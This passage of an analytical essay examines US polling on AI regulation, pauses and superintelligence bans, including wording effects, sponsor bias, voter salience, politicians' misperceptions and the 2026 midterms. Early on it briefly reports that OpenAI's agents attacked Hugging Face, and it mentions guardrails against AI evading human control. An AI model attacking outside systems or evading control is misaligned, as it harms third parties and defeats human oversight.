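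Quinnipiac's question about what companies should do comes closer to policy. In response, 77 percent chose stopping or slowing, but slowing was more popular than stopping by about three to two. CBS News likewise summarized its September poll, in the full headline of *Will AI harm humans?*, as showing that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Even the 30 percent in Quinnipiac's poll who wanted to stop chose a halt lasting only until somebody could evaluate the systems' safety, which is much milder than the decades-long halt that MIRI's researchers think may be necessary.

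The incidents of summer 2026 seem to have had little effect on general attitudes toward AI. In September, 53 percent told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, which the pollster called little changed from March, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The share was 44 percent in April 2025, but most of the increase came before the summer. The question was about everyday life, and a question about catastrophe might have shown a bigger shift.

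### The same ban against two alternatives

The best evidence on the effect of wording comes from surveys that put similar proposals to the same people in different ways. The AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. The ban won by 63 percent to 17. When the alternative was mandatory standards instead of no regulation, support for a ban fell to 21 percent. Most people who chose the ban in the first question therefore seem to have been rejecting a lack of rules.

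Responses about local data centres shifted in the same direction, but by less. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, 57 percent chose to ban data centres from their area. The share choosing the identically worded ban fell to 38 percent when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to meet safety, security and transparency rules.

Supporters of a halt have good reason to question these results, because the institute told people that the mandatory standards would include guardrails to stop AI from evading human control. MIRI's researchers think nobody knows how to build such guardrails for superintelligence. If they are right, voters were choosing between a ban and a safety measure that does not exist, and naturally preferred the measure. From their point of view, it would be fairer to tell half the sample that experts disagree about whether the guardrails would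 work. The ban also covered everything beyond current systems, not only superintelligence.

A narrower prohibition had much more support in the same survey. Asked whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, 82 percent agreed and 8 percent disagreed. Since 66 percent preferred standards to a ban, at least 48 percent of the sample must have held both views. These views can be consistent, because someone can want today's companies to keep improving their products under rules but stop short of superhuman AI. However, the statement had no competing option, and people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements in polls.

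The Future of Life Institute's poll has the same weakness, because people could support several forms of caution without having to pick one. An immediate pause had 64 percent support and slow, heavily regulated development had 73 percent, so at least 37 percent supported both. Regulating AI like software was at least as popular as the pause. The 64 percent who thought superhuman AI should wait or never be developed is a firmer figure, because people had to choose one option from a range that ran from never developing it to developing it as fast as possible. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports the "wait" and "never" answers separately, showing that less than half of this group wants a permanent ban.

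All these questions are about principles. Dean Ball, quoted by thezvi, objected to the 2025 statement, saying that any workable version of such a prohibition "would not feel nice to sign". None of the polls in the table covered foreign inspectors in American data centres, limits on what researchers may publish or military strikes on countries that cheat. Support for a treaty like MIRI's could be much lower than support for waiting until superintelligence is safe.

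### China and the price of caution

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted slowing AI because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Voters appear less worried about this than he is. In the December Fox News poll, about 8 in 10 preferred careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that when Quinnipiac asked people to choose between safety and staying at the forefront of AI innovation, 81 percent chose safety and 14 percent chose innovation. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half said competing with China was highly important, while about 8 in 10 said the same of keeping AI under human control.

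But few people object to the word "careful", and Fox News did not ask a matching group the same question without China in it, so the effect of mentioning China is unknown. People do give some weight to the argument about competition. In a Bryson Gillette poll, 59 percent called competition with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI. None of these pollsters asked whether the United States should stop even if China carries on, which is the harder question a legislator weighing an American pause needs answered.

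Poll answers can change a great deal when the question states a cost. In a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37 percent of respondents said they would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell by more than a third, to 23 percent, if the centre added just $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 percent if it added $50.

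That result helps opponents of data centres, but it should also worry people who want a pause, because a pause has drawbacks too. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards did mention slower AI development, but that is hardly a drawback for most Americans, who already think AI is moving too fast. Mentioning delayed cancer treatments or smaller pensions would test their support more seriously. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 83 percent called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, which performs as well as skilled human experts. Some of them might stop supporting a pause if the question said that patients would wait longer for a cure. A fair question would also state the risks of continuing AI development, which some experts think include a substantial chance of extinction.

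### Polls that advocates paid for

The two surveys most useful to advocates come from groups promoting a position, and each group's headline result suits its position. The Future of Life Institute, which wants a prohibition on superintelligence, found majority support for waiting. The AI Policy Institute, which describes its research as independent, found that voters prefer standards to a ban. It announced an earlier poll of 2,830 likely voters in contested congressional districts, *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), with a statement from an AI Policy Network official that the results were why "we need AI legislation now".

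Independent polls also show large majorities for safety rules and slower development, so neither group appears to have invented the public mood it reports. Sponsors have more influence over which options they offer and what they tell people first. Before asking about superhuman AI, Bryson Gillette gave people a written description that said many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The description also mentioned enormous benefits and extreme risks. Such an introduction is reasonable for an unfamiliar subject, but most voters have not heard it, so the results partly measure what people think after a short briefing.

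Some answers also suggest confusion. About 23 percent of respondents called the potential extinction of humanity a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. A few may have meant it, but others probably lost track of the rating scale or meant that extinction itself would be bad.

The sponsor's use of the 5 percent figure is a bigger problem. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said in its announcement that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5 percent who wanted development as quickly as possible. That 95 percent includes people who gave no clear answer and people who were happy for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes. Altogether, 16 percent accepted development under current conditions, and another 16 percent gave no clear answer.

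Support for unregulated development was also higher when people could approve of more than one approach. Among the 15 percent of adults who knew least about what AI can do, 39 percent supported unrestricted development. Those supporters alone make up about 6 percent of all adults, more than the 5 percent in the headline.

### How much people care

Legislators will also want to know whether AI would affect how people vote. In The Argument's poll, only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not name it as one of those issues.

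Jain's title says these voters don't care, which goes too far. People may leave AI off a list of two because they expect the danger later, or because they doubt politicians can do anything about it. Some may have called extinction likely without really believing it. Whatever the reason, politicians can ignore these voters for now with little electoral risk. The poll also predates the Hugging Face attack. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 74 percent expected AI to become a more important political issue, although people are not very good at predicting what they will care about.

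Low public interest is a bigger obstacle to maximal demands than to moderate ones. A legislator can support an audit law that most voters mildly favour and few companies oppose. Companies and investors would strongly oppose a pause, so a legislator who backed one would need voters willing to reward the decision. Broad agreement in a poll would not be enough. Organised supporters could meet some of that need, though Leicht worries that politicians would see them as manufactured.

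### Whether politicians misjudge voters

No published study seems to have asked legislators to estimate their constituents' views on AI, so the second part of the claim rests on analogy with other issues. The best-known study, *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* by David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018), compared 3,765 American politicians' estimates of opinion in their districts, collected in 2012 and 2014, with voters' actual views on nine issues. State politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, Republicans more so. In an early draft based on the 2012 survey, the average error was more than 20 percentage points for conservative politicians and several points for liberal ones.

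Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians learn about public opinion from the people who contact them, among whom Republicans were overrepresented. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues (2019), found that senior congressional staff who relied more on business and conservative groups for information had a more distorted picture of constituents' opinions. If AI companies talk to legislative offices more often than worried voters do, politicians could underestimate support for AI regulation in the same way.

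Later studies support the finding that political elites misjudge public opinion, but they differ on the direction of the error. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues (2024) interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland and found that most of them also overestimated how conservative voters were. But Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira (2024), in *The People Think What I Think*, studied lobbyists, civil servants and other unelected American elites and found no consistent conservative bias in their estimates, but a tendency to assume that the public shared their own opinions.

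The two explanations lead to different predictions about AI. If politicians overestimate how conservative the public is, they should underestimate support for binding rules on AI companies, at least if they see such rules as a left-wing cause. If they project their own views onto the public, a legislator who dismisses the danger will underestimate public support, and one who fears extinction will overestimate it.

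Researchers who test how well politicians estimate public opinion on AI will also have to decide which poll result to count as correct. Suppose a legislator guesses that 40 percent of voters would support banning more powerful AI. That guess is 23 points too low compared with the AI Policy Institute's question about a ban or no regulation, but 19 points too high compared with the question about a ban or mandatory standards. Researchers would need to show legislators the exact question voters answered, including the alternative, and ask for separate estimates on audits, a slowdown and a ban.

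Even clear evidence that policymakers have misjudged public opinion might not correct their mistake. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter (2021) offered 2,346 American legislators data on opinion in their own districts. Only 11 percent looked at it, and those who did were no more accurate about their constituents' views afterwards. Advocates who present a poll will probably not change many minds with it alone.

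### The elections of November 2026

Elections show what people do when support for AI rules competes with their other concerns. Smith writes that AI was rarely the headline issue in the midterm campaigns. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) gives it a larger role, calling it a newly prominent issue that candidates of both parties campaigned on. The law firm mentions lost jobs, electricity bills blamed on data centres and children's use of chatbots, none of which involves losing control of AI.

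Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also noted that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly. The groups' results are compatible with AI having little effect on voters, since the safety groups may have backed candidates who would have won anyway in a good year for Democrats.

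The Democratic victory is poor evidence of demand for AI rules. In the AP-NORC poll six weeks earlier, 23 percent trusted Democrats more on AI and 21 percent trusted Republicans more, so AI gave few people a reason to choose one party over the other. Smith links a $2.5 trillion sell-off of technology shares after the vote to the new make-up of Congress. If that is right, the sell-off is evidence of what investors expected legislators to do, but not much evidence of why people voted as they did.

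In local ballots on data centres, stated opposition did turn into votes. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, and voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). But opponents talked about energy bills, water and pollution, and the Politico poll had already shown how strongly people react to higher energy bills. Advocates can't treat a vote against a local data centre as a vote to pause AI. The measures do suggest that people will act on AI when it affects them directly, as extinction risk has not yet done.

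### What an advocate can tell a legislator

An advocate can accurately say that most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and that more than 8 in 10 would require independent safety standards even if those standards slowed development. This holds in both parties, though the wording matters for a Republican audience. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said development was too fast. The gap was much smaller when the AI Policy Institute asked about a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, which 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans supported.

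Someone asking for a ban can cite a poll in which 64 percent of adults wanted superhuman AI to be delayed until it is proven safe or never built. They should also say who paid for the poll, and that a ban on more powerful AI lost heavily in another poll when voters could choose mandatory standards. "Most Americans want to ban superintelligence" is misleading without the condition about safety, and "95 percent oppose it" is false.

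Moderate advocates can also overstate what the polls support. The voters who preferred standards to a ban had in mind compulsory measures that would keep AI under human control, not a law under which each company writes its own plan. In the same survey, 65 percent preferred a required government review of the most capable models to a voluntary one, and 68 percent preferred a formal review like the one for new drugs to a light-touch approach. California, New York and Illinois require neither kind of review. On the plainest reading of the polls, the public wants more than these states have enacted but less than an immediate, open-ended halt.

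An advocate has much weaker grounds for telling a legislator that voters will punish inaction, or that the legislator has misread the district. A poll of that district would be more useful, especially if it included the main alternatives, a realistic cost and a question about which issues would decide people's votes.
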